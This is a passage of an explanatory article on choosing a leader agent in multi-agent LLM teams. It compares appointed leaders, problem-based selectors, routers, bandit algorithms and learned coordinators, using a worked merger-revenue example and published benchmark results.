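# Choosing a leader for a team of AI agents, and the risks of central control

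## What a leader does in a team of AI agents

A team of AI agents is a group of programs, each built on a large language model, that work together on one task. Developers have built such teams for web research, financial analysis and programming. Many of these teams have a leader, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts, checks the results and decides the final answer. Workers carry out the assigned parts and report back to the leader. Some developers call the leader an "orchestrator", "coordinator" or "lead agent", and the workers "subagents" or "delegates". The leader and workers may run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, so there remains the question of how to choose a leader and whether to have one at all.

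### Agents and teams

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software carries out the actions the model writes, such as a web search or a few lines of code, and returns the results to the model. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

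*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the loop formally. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$ of what it has done and seen so far, beginning with the text of the task. The model uses that history to pick an action, $a_t = \pi(h_t)$. The environment returns an observation, $o_t = E(a_t)$, and the system adds the action and observation to the history, $h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the system cuts off whatever exceeds the limit. This is one practical reason to use a team, since each worker has its own context window and passes on only a summary.

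Some chains of language models have no leader. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes agents, which direct their own process, from workflows, in which models follow a path that a programmer has set in code. If the code always sends a draft from one model to a second model for translation, the programmer has already divided the work and no model needs to lead. The distinction is not always clear, because the guide lists the pattern with a central model and several workers as a workflow, even though the central model works out the subtasks itself after reading the input.

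A team also needs a common task. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes companies in which a personnel agent, a finance agent and an IT agent each look after their own department and exchange messages where their duties meet. These agents are at most colleagues, not a team, because they have no joint answer to deliver and so don't need anyone to decide it.

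### The leader's work, with an example

Suppose a company has agreed to buy a competitor, and an investor asks four agents how the merger will affect the company's revenue. One agent leads the other three. The filings agent studies what both firms have filed with the securities regulator, the news agent studies the news (including news about the competition authorities), and the operations agent studies operating data such as sales by region. This division follows an example that Kim and colleagues give from a benchmark of questions for entry-level financial analysts. A single agent had worked through the same kinds of source one after another and covered them too thinly.

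In a team with a leader, the leader has to work out how the agents' findings affect one another. Suppose the filings agent adds up the two firms' sales, the news agent finds that the authorities will probably force the sale of one division, and the operations agent finds that the firms share many customers, some of whom will cut their orders after the merger. The filings agent's total is then too high for two reasons, and it cannot detect either one. The leader has to notice the problem and send the filings agent back for a total without the division. Kim and colleagues would call this coordination, the strategic direction of what the agents do, which they distinguish from communication, the passing of messages, such as reporting the total.

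Anthropic's Research feature answers users' questions by searching the web and connected documents. Its lead agent reads the query, plans an approach and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It judges how much effort the question needs; Anthropic suggests one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and more than ten workers for complex research. It then creates the workers and gives each a brief with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. The workers search separately and return their findings. The leader combines these and decides whether to send out more workers. When it stops, another agent adds the citations.

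The workers' results depend heavily on the instructions the leader gives them. Early versions of the lead agent wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The merger team would have the same problem if the leader told all three workers to look into the merger. Reid and colleagues see this as a general weakness, because workers usually cannot see the whole task and so are badly placed to fix a poor division of it, which means the leader's limitations become those of the system.

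A leader also has limits. In the Research feature as Anthropic described it in June 2025, the lead agent waits for its whole batch of workers to finish before it proceeds. It cannot steer them while they work, and they cannot coordinate among themselves. A news agent in such a system might learn of the forced sale within a minute, but the filings agent would keep using the wrong total until the next round.

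The leader's power over the answer depends on how the team is designed. Kim and colleagues list four settings: how the leader combines the workers' outputs (such as by majority vote or weighted synthesis), whether it may override a worker, whether memory persists between rounds, and what ends the work. For example, a leader that only counted votes could not correct the revenue total, because none of the three reports contains the correction.

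### Four layouts and their links

Kim and colleagues sort teams into four layouts according to who may message whom. The last column of the table shows each layout applied to the four agents in the merger example.

| Layout | Who may message whom | How the final answer comes about | Links in the merger team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent sends its output to an aggregator; agents do not message one another | The aggregator strings the outputs together | 4, all to the aggregator |
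| Centralised | The leader and each worker; workers do not message one another | The leader decides | 3 |
| Decentralised | Every agent and every other agent | Rounds of debate lead to a consensus | 6 |
| Hybrid | As in the centralised layout, and some workers also message one another | The leader decides, after some exchange among workers | 4 to 6 |

The aggregator in the independent layout is not a leader, because it does not compare the outputs or take a vote. The investor would receive the inflated total and the news of the forced sale in the same document, with nothing to connect them. The decentralised layout is the usual form of a flat team, in which equal agents communicate directly and decide by discussion, vote or shared rules. Reid and colleagues call a similar layout a collaborative swarm.

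Some products combine layouts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, offers "agent teams" that are close to the hybrid. Anthropic describes a lead agent that fills a shared task list, creates the teammates and combines their findings, while the teammates message each other directly. The tool's ordinary subagents return their results to the agent that called them, as in a centralised team, but Anthropic says they can also message one another if the main agent named them when it created them.

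A common argument for having a leader is simple arithmetic. A leader with $n$ workers needs $n$ links, one to each. In a flat team each of $n$ agents has a link to the $n-1$ others, and since that counts every link twice, the team needs

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

links. Fifty workers under a leader need 50 links; fifty equals need 1,225. Growth is where the two differ most. A fifty-first worker costs the leader one more link, whereas a fifty-first equal adds fifty.

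The arithmetic is correct, but a leader reduces only the other agents' links. The leader of fifty workers has fifty links, about as many as each agent in a flat team of fifty, which has forty-nine. In small teams there is little to reduce. A leader with three workers needs three links, and so do three equals, although the team with the leader has one more agent. The link count also doesn't measure the number of messages. Kim and colleagues count $rn$ exchanges for $r$ rounds under a leader and $dn$ for $d$ rounds of debate, which makes sense if a post to the whole group counts once. By that measure neither layout has a built-in advantage, and the one with fewer rounds needs fewer exchanges. However, the other $n-1$ agents in a debate must still read each post, which takes up context. The link count is best treated as a warning about large flat teams in which every agent really does talk to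 every other.

### Three questions about leadership, and two meanings of choosing

People often conflate three questions about leadership among agents: whether the team should have a leader, who chooses it, and when. An experiment in which centralised teams beat flat ones can help show whether to have a leader, but not who should pick it, because the experimenters normally assigned the role themselves.

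The designers, a selector or the agents can choose the leader, or it can be chosen at random. A selector is a model, program or rule that reads the problem description (the text of the task before any work has begun) and names the leader. Anthropic describes similar routing for ordinary workflows, in which a classifier or language model reads an incoming request and directs it to a suitable process. For the merger question, a selector might pick an agent with instructions for financial analysis over one set up for programming. An election is any procedure by which the agents themselves settle on one leader.

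A team's leader can be chosen once for all problems, separately for each problem, or during the work. Designers fixed the leader of Anthropic's Research feature before any user typed a query, although that leader decides how many workers to create for each query. A selector acts once per problem. Agents might hold an election at the start or only after a leader has stopped responding, and a rota could pass the role on after every round. Designers could also combine these options, for example by appointing the merger team's leader and providing for an election in case it fails.

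"Choosing a leader" also has two meanings. In distributed computing, the study of how separate machines work together over a network, it means getting all the machines to agree on exactly one leader. Election algorithms often pick the machine with the highest identification number. The number doesn't measure merit, but it doesn't need to, because the machines run the same program and any of them would do.

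The other problem is finding the agent that will lead best. It arises when the agents differ in their models, instructions or tools, so that one would divide the merger question more sensibly than another. Far less is known about this problem. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in one team, they saw hints that some models suit leading and others suit carrying out the work, but they left a systematic study to future research.

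Solving one of these problems can leave the other unsolved. If the merger team let the highest number win, it would have an undisputed leader, but that leader might well be the agent worst at dividing the work. A good selector could name the right agent and still leave the team in confusion if the operations agent never received the announcement and kept taking orders from an earlier leader. A vote among the agents may produce agreement, but it is easily mistaken for a judgement of quality when the voters had little evidence about who would lead well.

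### Where the views part

There are five main views on how to fill the role. The first is that designers should appoint the leader in advance, so they can test it and refine its instructions before anyone uses the team. The second is that a selector should choose, because different problems call for different leaders. The third is that the agents should elect a leader, because they can respond to what happens during the work and replace a leader that has failed. The fourth is that agents should be chosen by lot or take turns, which requires no judgement of merit and keeps the role from settling on one agent. The fifth is that the team should have no leader and the agents should settle the answer as equals.

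The disagreement is over three points. The first is whether a leader improves the results, since it adds checking and direction but also uses more messages and tokens. Kim and colleagues found large gains on some tasks and large losses on others. The second is what happens when the leader fails. Every message in a centralised team passes through the leader, which makes it a single point of failure, a part whose failure stops or corrupts the whole system. A leader that keeps sending out wrong instructions may be harder to notice than one that stops responding. The third is whether agents trust one another too much. A worker may accept a mistaken brief from its leader, or a leader may accept a mistaken revenue figure from a worker, with less checking than the sender's reliability warrants. Agents in flat teams can also talk each other into an error.

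## The case for a leader appointed in advance

A leader appointed in advance keeps the role whatever the user asks. An elected leader could also hold the plan and check the results, so the main advantage of appointment is that the builder knows which agent will lead and can test it, correct its instructions and train it.

### The leader's loop in the merger example

For the investor's question about the merger, the leader judges how much work is needed, splits it among the filings, news and operations agents, and writes a brief for each. In the filings agent's brief, the leader might ask for both firms' sales last year, broken down by division, in a table with a reference for every figure. It would also name the regulator's database as the place to search and tell the agent to ignore press reports. The breakdown matters because a total alone would be little use if the competition authorities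 later forced the sale of a division.

The leader sends out the three briefs together. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent starts three to five workers at once, and each uses three or more tools at once. Early versions searched one source after another. Anthropic reports that these two changes cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries.

Suppose the filings agent reports sales of \$400 million for the buyer and \$250 million for the competitor. The news agent reports that the authorities will probably force the sale of a division that brings in \$60 million. The operations agent expects customers of both firms to cut their orders by \$30 million. Simple subtraction gives \$560 million. However, some of those customers may buy from the division that the company has to sell, in which case the leader would deduct their orders twice. It has to plan another round and ask the operations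 agent how much of the \$30 million falls in that division. If the answer is \$10 million, the estimate in millions becomes

$$400 + 250 - 60 - (30 - 10) = 570.$$

The leader must then decide whether to stop. It could ask how likely the forced sale is, but every round uses time and tokens. Some builders limit the number of rounds; Kim and colleagues, for example, allowed their leaders at most five. Without good rules, a model may work longer than it needs to, as Anthropic's early agents often did when they already had sufficient results. Once the leader stops, it writes the answer, \$570 million, with a warning that the authorities have not yet decided.

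None of the three reports contains the double deduction, so an agent can find it only by comparing two of them. This is the main reason for keeping the whole plan in one place. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to refer to established information that the current step needed. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% at baseline and 8.3% in centralised teams. Flat teams also did well, at 11.2%.

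The leader can catch conflicting figures in the workers' reports, but it usually doesn't read the filings themselves. If the filings agent misread the competitor's sales as \$350 million and no other report mentioned those sales, the error would probably reach the investor.

### Testing and correcting a fixed leader

Anthropic's engineers built simulations with their system's exact instructions and tools and watched the agents work step by step. Early agents created 50 workers for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted one another with updates. The engineers dealt with such faults mainly by rewriting the agents' instructions. They started with about 20 test queries, which were enough because early changes had such large effects. A change in wording might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%.

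If the same agent always leads, any correction the builder makes to it applies to every later query. If any of five agents might lead, the builder has to test each one on the same 20 queries, for a total of 100 runs, and may find a different fault in each. The builder also has to check that the workers understand briefs written by each of the five.

A known leader also helps people find out what went wrong. Users told Anthropic that its agents were "not finding obvious information", and the engineers could not explain why until they recorded every step of the agents' work. In the merger team, a person who noticed that the answer didn't mention shared customers would start by checking the leader's briefs. If none of the briefs covered shared customers, the leader divided the work badly. If one did, either the operations agent missed them or the leader left them out of the answer.

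A team can still be unpredictable when its leader is appointed in advance. Anthropic warns that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how the workers behave, so a builder who edits the leader's instructions has to test the whole team again.

### Anthropic's gain and its cost

Anthropic published the best-known result in favour of an appointed leader in June 2025. A team with Claude Opus 4 as leader and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team split the companies among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

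The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic found that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about fifteen times as many, so a team costs nearly four times as much as a single agent if the price per token is the same. The company recommends teams only where the answer is worth the extra cost. It also advises against them where all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another's work, which it said was true of most programming tasks at the time.

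These figures come from Anthropic's own test, and they don't isolate the leader's contribution. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. It concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. Some of the 90.2% may therefore come from using more tokens. A single agent with four times the tokens might have closed part of the gap, though it would have had to fit everything into one context window. The test also compared the team only with a single agent, so it gives little evidence about whether a flat team or one with an elected leader would have done as well.

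### An early test with household helpers

*Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares teams of agents that differ in little except their leader. The agents controlled humanoid helpers in a simulated home. To prepare afternoon tea, for example, the helpers had to find items like chocolate and juice and carry them to the coffee table. Each agent could see only what was in its own room and in open containers. The agents took turns sending messages, then acted, then repeated the cycle. Without an appointed leader, they repeated information and interrupted one another's work.

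The researchers appointed a leader by adding a description of the team's organisation to the agents' instructions. They ran each kind of team from 20 random starting positions and counted the time steps it needed.

| Team of three | Reduction in time with an appointed leader | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-3.5 agents | 9.76% | below 0.05 |
| One GPT-4 and two GPT-3.5 agents | 9.61% | 0.08 |
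| Three GPT-4 agents | 5.28% | 0.20 |

All three teams got faster, and the leader added few messages or even saved some. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks because the p-values are one-sided, counting only the chance of a result in the leader's favour. Under a two-sided test, which also allows for leaders that slow a team down, the p-value for GPT-3.5 would be about 0.09, and none of the three results would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Guo and colleagues mention improvements of up to 30% in their introduction, but these three averages are all below 10%. The experiment is best read as an early sign that naming a leader can help a team coordinate a little better with few extra messages, at least among models that are now old.

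### Training only the leader

Builders can train a fixed leader as well as rewrite its instructions. In *How to Train a Leader*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) trained one model to lead three others that they left untrained. This leader has a narrower job than the one in the merger team because it doesn't split the task. Each peer answers the whole question, and the leader reads their answers and writes its own. The peers then use the leader's answer to revise theirs. After five rounds, the leader's last answer counts as the team's.

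The training shows the leader a question together with one answer from each peer, and the leader writes a group of $G$ answers of its own. Answer $i$ earns a reward $R_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, with a further reward for correct formatting. Leaving the formatting aside, the training compares each reward with the average for the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

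It then makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The peers write their answers before the training begins, so the training takes little compute.

Estornell and colleagues left out questions that the peers answered correctly at least 75% of the time, because a leader that saw many of these might learn to copy its peers instead of checking them. This raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 0.869 to 0.882.

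The table gives a team's accuracy under each of three leaders on BBH, on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic and professional subjects, and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The team always had the same three peers, one copy of each model. The last row gives the accuracy of the three models when they debated without a leader.

| Team | MMLU | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B leads, untrained | 0.731 | 0.764 | 0.697 |
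| Qwen-2.5 7B leads, trained | 0.759 | 0.865 | 0.750 |
| Gemma-2 9B leads, untrained | 0.738 | 0.759 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-2 9B leads, trained | 0.750 | 0.813 | 0.697 |
| Llama-3.1 8B leads, untrained | 0.714 | 0.741 | 0.662 |
| Llama-3.1 8B leads, trained | 0.741 | 0.771 | 0.720 |
| Debate among the three models | 0.771 | 0.785 | 0.653 |

Training improved every leader on every benchmark. With Gemma leading, the team's accuracy on BBH rose from 0.759 to 0.813, higher than the debate's. The debate still beat all three trained leaders on MMLU and the trained Llama on BBH. Qwen overtook the debate on MMLU, with 0.782, only after it was first trained on worked examples in which a model starts down a wrong path and corrects itself. Trained leaders did best against the debate in mathematics, where even Gemma was ahead by 0.044.

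Much of the improvement came from the model getting better at answering questions, with or without a team. Qwen alone scored 0.733 on BBH before training and 0.855 after both stages. With the team, the trained model scored 0.882. Five rounds with three peers and a leader take 20 generated answers, while the model alone needs one, so a builder might well train the leader and then leave out the team.

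There is still some evidence that the leader learned to lead. When Estornell and colleagues trained Qwen on the questions without its peers' answers and then put it in charge of the team, it scored only 0.783 on BBH, about 0.1 less than the leader trained with those answers. A builder must know which model will lead before training it this way, so this is a better argument for appointing a leader in advance than any result about leaders in general.

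### Which seat the strongest model should take

A builder with one strong model and several weaker ones can make the strong one the leader, as Anthropic did. This is the natural choice because a bad plan spoils every worker's effort, and because a team needs only one leader but many workers, so it costs less to use the expensive model as the leader. But the workers do the searching, and the leader of the merger team couldn't correct for a forced sale that the news agent had failed to find.

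Kim and colleagues tested both arrangements on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions that require consulting several websites. They used teams of one leader and three workers, and paired a strong and a weak model from each of three companies.

| Strong and weak model | Strong leader, weak workers | Weak leader, strong workers | Strong models throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
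| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

The strong workers did better each time, but only by 0.02 to 0.05, or two to five of the benchmark's 100 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 0.04 or 0.05. The agreement among the three families is also weak evidence, because three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. Kim and colleagues also give two different scores for the team of only strong Claude models, 0.43 in the table of results and 0.32 in a chart. The weak leader with strong workers would be clearly better than that team if the lower score is right, and about equal if the higher one is.

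A team with strong workers also has more strong models than a team with a strong leader, three rather than one. The result may simply mean that three strong models are better than one, and three would normally cost more.

Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulated home by keeping the same mixture of agents and changing only which one led. Teams of three and of five finished sooner, with less communication, when GPT-4 led than when GPT-3.5 did. The leader was also one of the helpers, so GPT-4 did household tasks whether or not it led. The two findings are therefore compatible. If a team has only one strong model, the household experiment supports making it the leader. A builder who can afford strong workers should probably not replace them with weaker ones to pay for a strong leader, although there is little evidence for this.

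Mixing models can also hurt a team for reasons that have little to do with how strong the models are. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are both strong, but the lowest score Kim and colleagues recorded in these centralised teams, 0.17, came from Gemini 2.5 Pro leading GPT-5 workers. Builders would benefit from testing a leader with the workers it will actually have.

### One leader for every problem

The main objection to appointing a leader in advance is that no single leader can suit every problem. An agent that divides up a question about a merger sensibly may be poor at planning a program or a proof. Its builder has tested it only on the kinds of problem they thought of, and users may bring other kinds.

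Those who favour appointment can reply that a better leader needs replacing less often. In tests by Estornell and colleagues, an untrained Qwen leader struggled to do better than the individual members of its team. After training, it came first in six of the seven groups of subjects in MMLU, all except biology, and at every level of difficulty. Using a stronger model as leader can also help, as GPT-4 did in the simulated home.

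The results for the three leaders also give a rough idea of how much a team could gain by changing its leader to suit the problem. Before training, Gemma was the best leader on MMLU and Qwen was the best on the other two benchmarks. Switching to Gemma for MMLU would have raised the score there by 0.007, which is within the margin of error. After training, Qwen was the best leader on all three benchmarks, so switching would have gained nothing.

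This reply is weaker for problems unlike those used in training. Estornell and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same benchmarks and trained a separate leader for each team they tried. A leader trained this way might do much worse with new workers or an unfamiliar kind of task. Their three models were also similar in size and had no special tools. The objection is stronger when one agent can search company filings and another can run code. Even among similar models, an average over a whole benchmark can hide differences between subjects, and a team that recognised a biology question might still do better under another leader.

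## The case for choosing the leader from the problem description

A selector might put a financial agent in charge of a question about a merger's effect on revenue and a legal agent in charge of one about the merger contract. This makes sense if the candidates have different strengths and the text of a problem shows which strengths it needs.

Let $x$ be the problem description, $p_i(x)$ the chance that the team succeeds if candidate $i$ leads, and $c_i(x)$ the cost of the work under that leader. The selector should choose

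$$i^*(x) = \arg\max_i \left[\, p_i(x) - \lambda\, c_i(x) \,\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the chance of success that the builder would give up to save one unit of cost. Nobody knows $p_i(x)$ in advance, and selectors differ mainly in how they estimate it. A language model can guess it from written profiles of the candidates. A classifier can predict it from earlier problems with known results, and a bandit algorithm can learn it by trying out different leaders on real problems. A learned coordinator gets its estimate from the results of whole runs and revises its choice as the work proceeds.

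### How much a good choice can gain

Suppose 60% of a team's problems are financial and 40% are legal, and either of two agents, X and Y, could lead the team. The table gives the team's success rate.

| Who leads | Financial problems | Legal problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Always Y | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| The better leader every time | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
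| The worse leader every time | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

If a selector picks the better leader with probability $q$ on both kinds of problem, the team succeeds at a rate of $0.53 + 0.29q$. This is higher than 0.68, the rate with X always in charge, when

$$q > \frac{0.68 - 0.53}{0.29} \approx 0.52.$$

A selector therefore needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. One that is right 80% of the time brings the rate to about 0.76.

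Builders should compare selectors by how often the team succeeds, rather than by how often the selector chooses the right leader. Always choosing X is right on 60% of problems, namely all the financial ones, and gives a success rate of 0.68. A selector that is right on 60% of each kind gives 0.70, because a wrong choice lowers the success rate by 0.35 on a legal problem and only 0.25 on a financial one.

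Selection also takes time and tokens. If the builder counts these as equivalent to a loss of $s$ in success rate, the selector must be right more than $(0.15 + s)/0.29$ of the time to be worth using. With $s = 0.03$ that is 62%, and once $s$ reaches 0.14 even a perfect selector isn't worth using.

The gain also shrinks when the candidates are alike. Suppose Y succeeded on 0.75 of financial problems and 0.55 of legal ones. Always choosing Y would still give 0.67, but a perfect selector would give only 0.70. A selector would have to be right 60% of the time to match X, and a selection penalty of 0.02 would cancel the whole gain. Estornell and colleagues' three leaders were closer to this case.

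### A model that reads profiles

The simplest selector is a language model that receives the problem and a profile of each candidate. The builder writes the profiles, which list each candidate's model, instructions, tools and subjects. The selector returns the name of one candidate, perhaps with an estimated chance of success for each. The software then gives the named agent the leader's instructions and the others the workers' instructions.

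This method needs no past results, so a builder can use it on the first day and add a candidate by writing another profile. But its estimates depend on the accuracy of the profiles, which the agents or their builders usually write. Suppose Y's profile lists expertise in company accounts, so the selector gives Y half of the financial problems as well as all the legal ones. The team's success rate then falls from 0.82 to 0.745, a loss of more than half of what the selector could have gained.

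Builders could replace the claims with a record of what each candidate has done. *Holos* (2026), a paper on a large multi-agent system, mentions one such method, ICL-Router. It learns a representation of each model's abilities and makes it easier to add new models. For choosing a leader, the record would have to include tests of leadership skill as well as subject knowledge.

### A classifier trained on past results

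To train a classifier, the builder collects problems with known answers and runs every candidate on each one. The classifier learns to predict from a problem's text which candidates will succeed. For each new problem, the classifier scores every candidate, and the software picks the one with the best balance of score and cost.

Researchers have built many such classifiers, called routers. A router normally picks one model to answer the question alone, so it chooses a worker rather than a leader. Results from routers still show how well software can match problems to models.

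Routers, which choose a model for each problem from its description, have had mixed results. *MasRouter* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four routers on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. They averaged 82.4%, 81.1%, 80.4% and 79.2%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best single model, averaged 80.5% without a router, so two of the four did worse than always using that model. This comparison is a little unfair to the routers, because some of them aim to save money as well as to be accurate.

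Although RouterDC was the best of those four, *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 0.28 on RLPR, a reasoning benchmark, while picking models at random scored 0.32. A router that works well with one set of problems and models may not work well with another.

In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a router on labels that named the best model for each question. With a pool of eight models from academic projects, the router scored 0.826 on MATH, and 0.702 and 0.616 on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. The best single model on each benchmark scored higher, at 0.863, 0.790 and 0.639. The comparison favors the single model, because Hahn and colleagues picked it separately for each benchmark and with hindsight. HumanEval's development set also had only 50 questions for the router to learn from. Still,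 a builder with so few labelled problems would probably do better to test the candidates and keep the best one.

A classifier for leaders would be harder to train. The builder has to run the whole team on each problem under each candidate, because a candidate's own answers don't show how well it divides a task. Two candidates and 1,000 problems would require 2,000 team runs. If a team uses about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, as Anthropic found, producing the labels would use about as many tokens as 30,000 chats.

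Skill at a subject isn't the same as skill at leading, as Estornell and colleagues found with the leader they trained without its peers' answers. Using scores from candidates working alone would save this money, but those scores measure only skill at the subject. If X is the better financial analyst but writes vague briefs, a router trained on X's own answers would choose the wrong leader for the financial problems.

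### Choosing the whole team from the question

MasRouter, the system that Yue and colleagues built, chooses more than one model. It turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then makes its choices in order:

1. It picks a layout, such as a chain of agents or a debate.
2. It estimates how hard the question is and sets the number of agents, up to six.
3. It fills the roles one at a time from a list of 26, taking into account the roles it has already filled. A tester, for example, might follow a programmer.
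4. It assigns a model to each role.

Training rewards the whole sequence for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty for cost, which is the formula at the start of this section applied to a team instead of a leader. MasRouter doesn't choose a leader, because none of the layouts available to it has one. Those layouts were a single line of reasoning, self-correction, repeated sampling, debate, a chain, and a network linking every agent to every other.

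Yue and colleagues then replaced one choice at a time with a random pick. The table shows the percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on 519 problems from MATH.

| Choice made at random | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.45 | 75.42 |
| Roles | 94.70 | 73.01 |
| Layout | 93.84 | 72.77 |
| Models | 93.36 | 71.08 |

Choosing the models made the most difference. With 519 problems, the standard error is nearly two percentage points, so the smaller drops on MATH could be due to chance. A random pick is also a weak baseline. Gemini 1.5 Flash alone scored 74.39 on the same MATH problems, about one point below the full system.

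MasRouter averaged 85.9% over the five benchmarks, and AFlow, the best of the other methods, averaged 84.2%. AFlow searches in advance for a good way to organise the work, and here it used a single model throughout. Choosing a new team for every question was therefore better than using a well-designed fixed team, but only by 1.7 points.

The evidence on cost is stronger. When Yue and colleagues removed the cost penalty, spending on GSM8K rose from \$1.59 to \$2.45 and accuracy hardly changed. With the penalty, the selector had learned to use cheaper teams on easier questions. That saving may be as good a reason to read the problem first as any gain in accuracy.

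MasRouter could also take in new models without extensive retraining. After Yue and colleagues added DeepSeek-V3 to the pool, MasRouter picked it 27% of the time on MATH and 12% on MMLU. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 84.25% to 85.40%.

### A bandit that learns from its own choices

A bandit algorithm does not need labelled problems. It tries different options, records how well each one does and gradually chooses the better ones more often, while still trying the others in case they improve.

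EXP3, a well-known bandit algorithm, gives each of $K$ options a weight $w_i$ and picks option $i$ with probability

$$p_i = (1-\gamma)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

The second term ensures that every option has at least a small chance of being chosen. After option $i$ earns a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, the algorithm adds $r/(K p_i)$ to the logarithm of its weight. Dividing by $p_i$ gives larger increases to options that the algorithm rarely tries, which makes up for their having fewer chances to earn rewards.

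Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2 and X and Y start with equal weights, so each has a 0.5 probability of leading. X leads on a problem and succeeds, earning a reward of 1. The logarithm of X's weight rises by $1/(2 \times 0.5) = 1$, and the probability of X leading the next problem becomes 0.68.

In this form, the algorithm does not use the problem description. X and Y do almost equally well overall, so a single bandit could not raise the success rate above 0.68. The builder would need one bandit for financial problems and another for legal ones, or a version that uses the description. With two separate bandits, the better leader for each type of problem would eventually lead 90% of the time, and the success rate would approach 0.79. That is 0.03 lower than if the better leader always led, because the bandits would continue to try the worse one.

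Hahn and colleagues compared a bandit, EXP3, with a language model, Gemini, at a related task. In their paper, the "leader" is the player who moves first, as in game theory. The leader chose the instructions on which a group of models would train, and the models then competed to answer them. Gemini saw numerical representations of the models and their current reputation scores. The comparison is only an analogy for choosing an agent to lead a team, because neither EXP3 nor Gemini chose an agent.

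The table also includes Sparta Alignment, an earlier method that picks instructions at random. All three methods trained the same nine models on pairs of better and worse answers. The AlpacaEval column shows another model's scores for how well instructions were followed, and the other columns show accuracy.

| What chose the instructions | AlpacaEval | GPQA (science) | MBPP | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
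| Gemini | 1.65 | 0.263 | 0.581 | 0.682 |
| Random choice | 7.53 | 0.313 | 0.634 | 0.686 |
| EXP3 bandit | 8.08 | 0.364 | 0.643 | 0.682 |

The bandit beat Gemini on three tests and tied on TruthfulQA. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the language model's greater expressive power did not help it choose better instructions. However, Gemini also did worse than random choice on all four tests, so much of the gap comes from Gemini's poor results rather than the bandit's good ones. Those results came from a pilot experiment, which may have differed in other ways. GPQA had only 99 test questions, so the bandit's lead there was ten questions.

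Averaged over all twelve benchmarks, the bandit beat random choice by only 0.024 and 0.007 in two groups of models and trailed it by 0.003 in the third. A builder shouldn't assume that a capable language model will choose leaders well, and should compare its choices with random ones before relying on it.

A bandit for choosing leaders would also learn slowly. Hahn and colleagues' bandit received a reward after every duel between two models, but a team may work for many minutes before anyone knows whether its answer is right. For some questions, such as how the merger will affect revenue, the answer may not be known for a year.

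### Difficulties that appear only during the work

The investor's question about the merger looks financial, so a selector would choose X. The hardest part turns out to be legal, but this becomes clear only when the news agent reports that the competition authorities will probably force a sale. Nobody knew this when the work began, so it could not have been in the problem description.

Suppose 12 of every 100 problems are legal problems whose descriptions look financial. A selector that classified every description correctly by its wording would give these to X, which succeeds at a rate of 0.50, instead of Y, which succeeds at 0.85. The team's overall success rate would fall from 0.82 to 0.778, which is almost a third of the possible gain, and reading the text more accurately could not prevent this loss.

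One answer is to choose again as the work proceeds. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned coordinator, called a "puppeteer", that reads the task and the work so far, then picks the next agent to act. Each agent combines a model with a way of reasoning, such as criticising or summarising, and sometimes a tool. The chosen agent adds its output to the record, and the coordinator keeps choosing until it picks an agent whose job is to end the work. A majority vote over the outputs decides the final answer.

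After each complete run, the coordinator receives a reward for the quality of the answer, minus a penalty for computation that grows with every step. Training then makes the choices it made in highly rewarded runs more likely. Dang and colleagues tested the system on mathematics, general knowledge, software and writing, both before and after this training.

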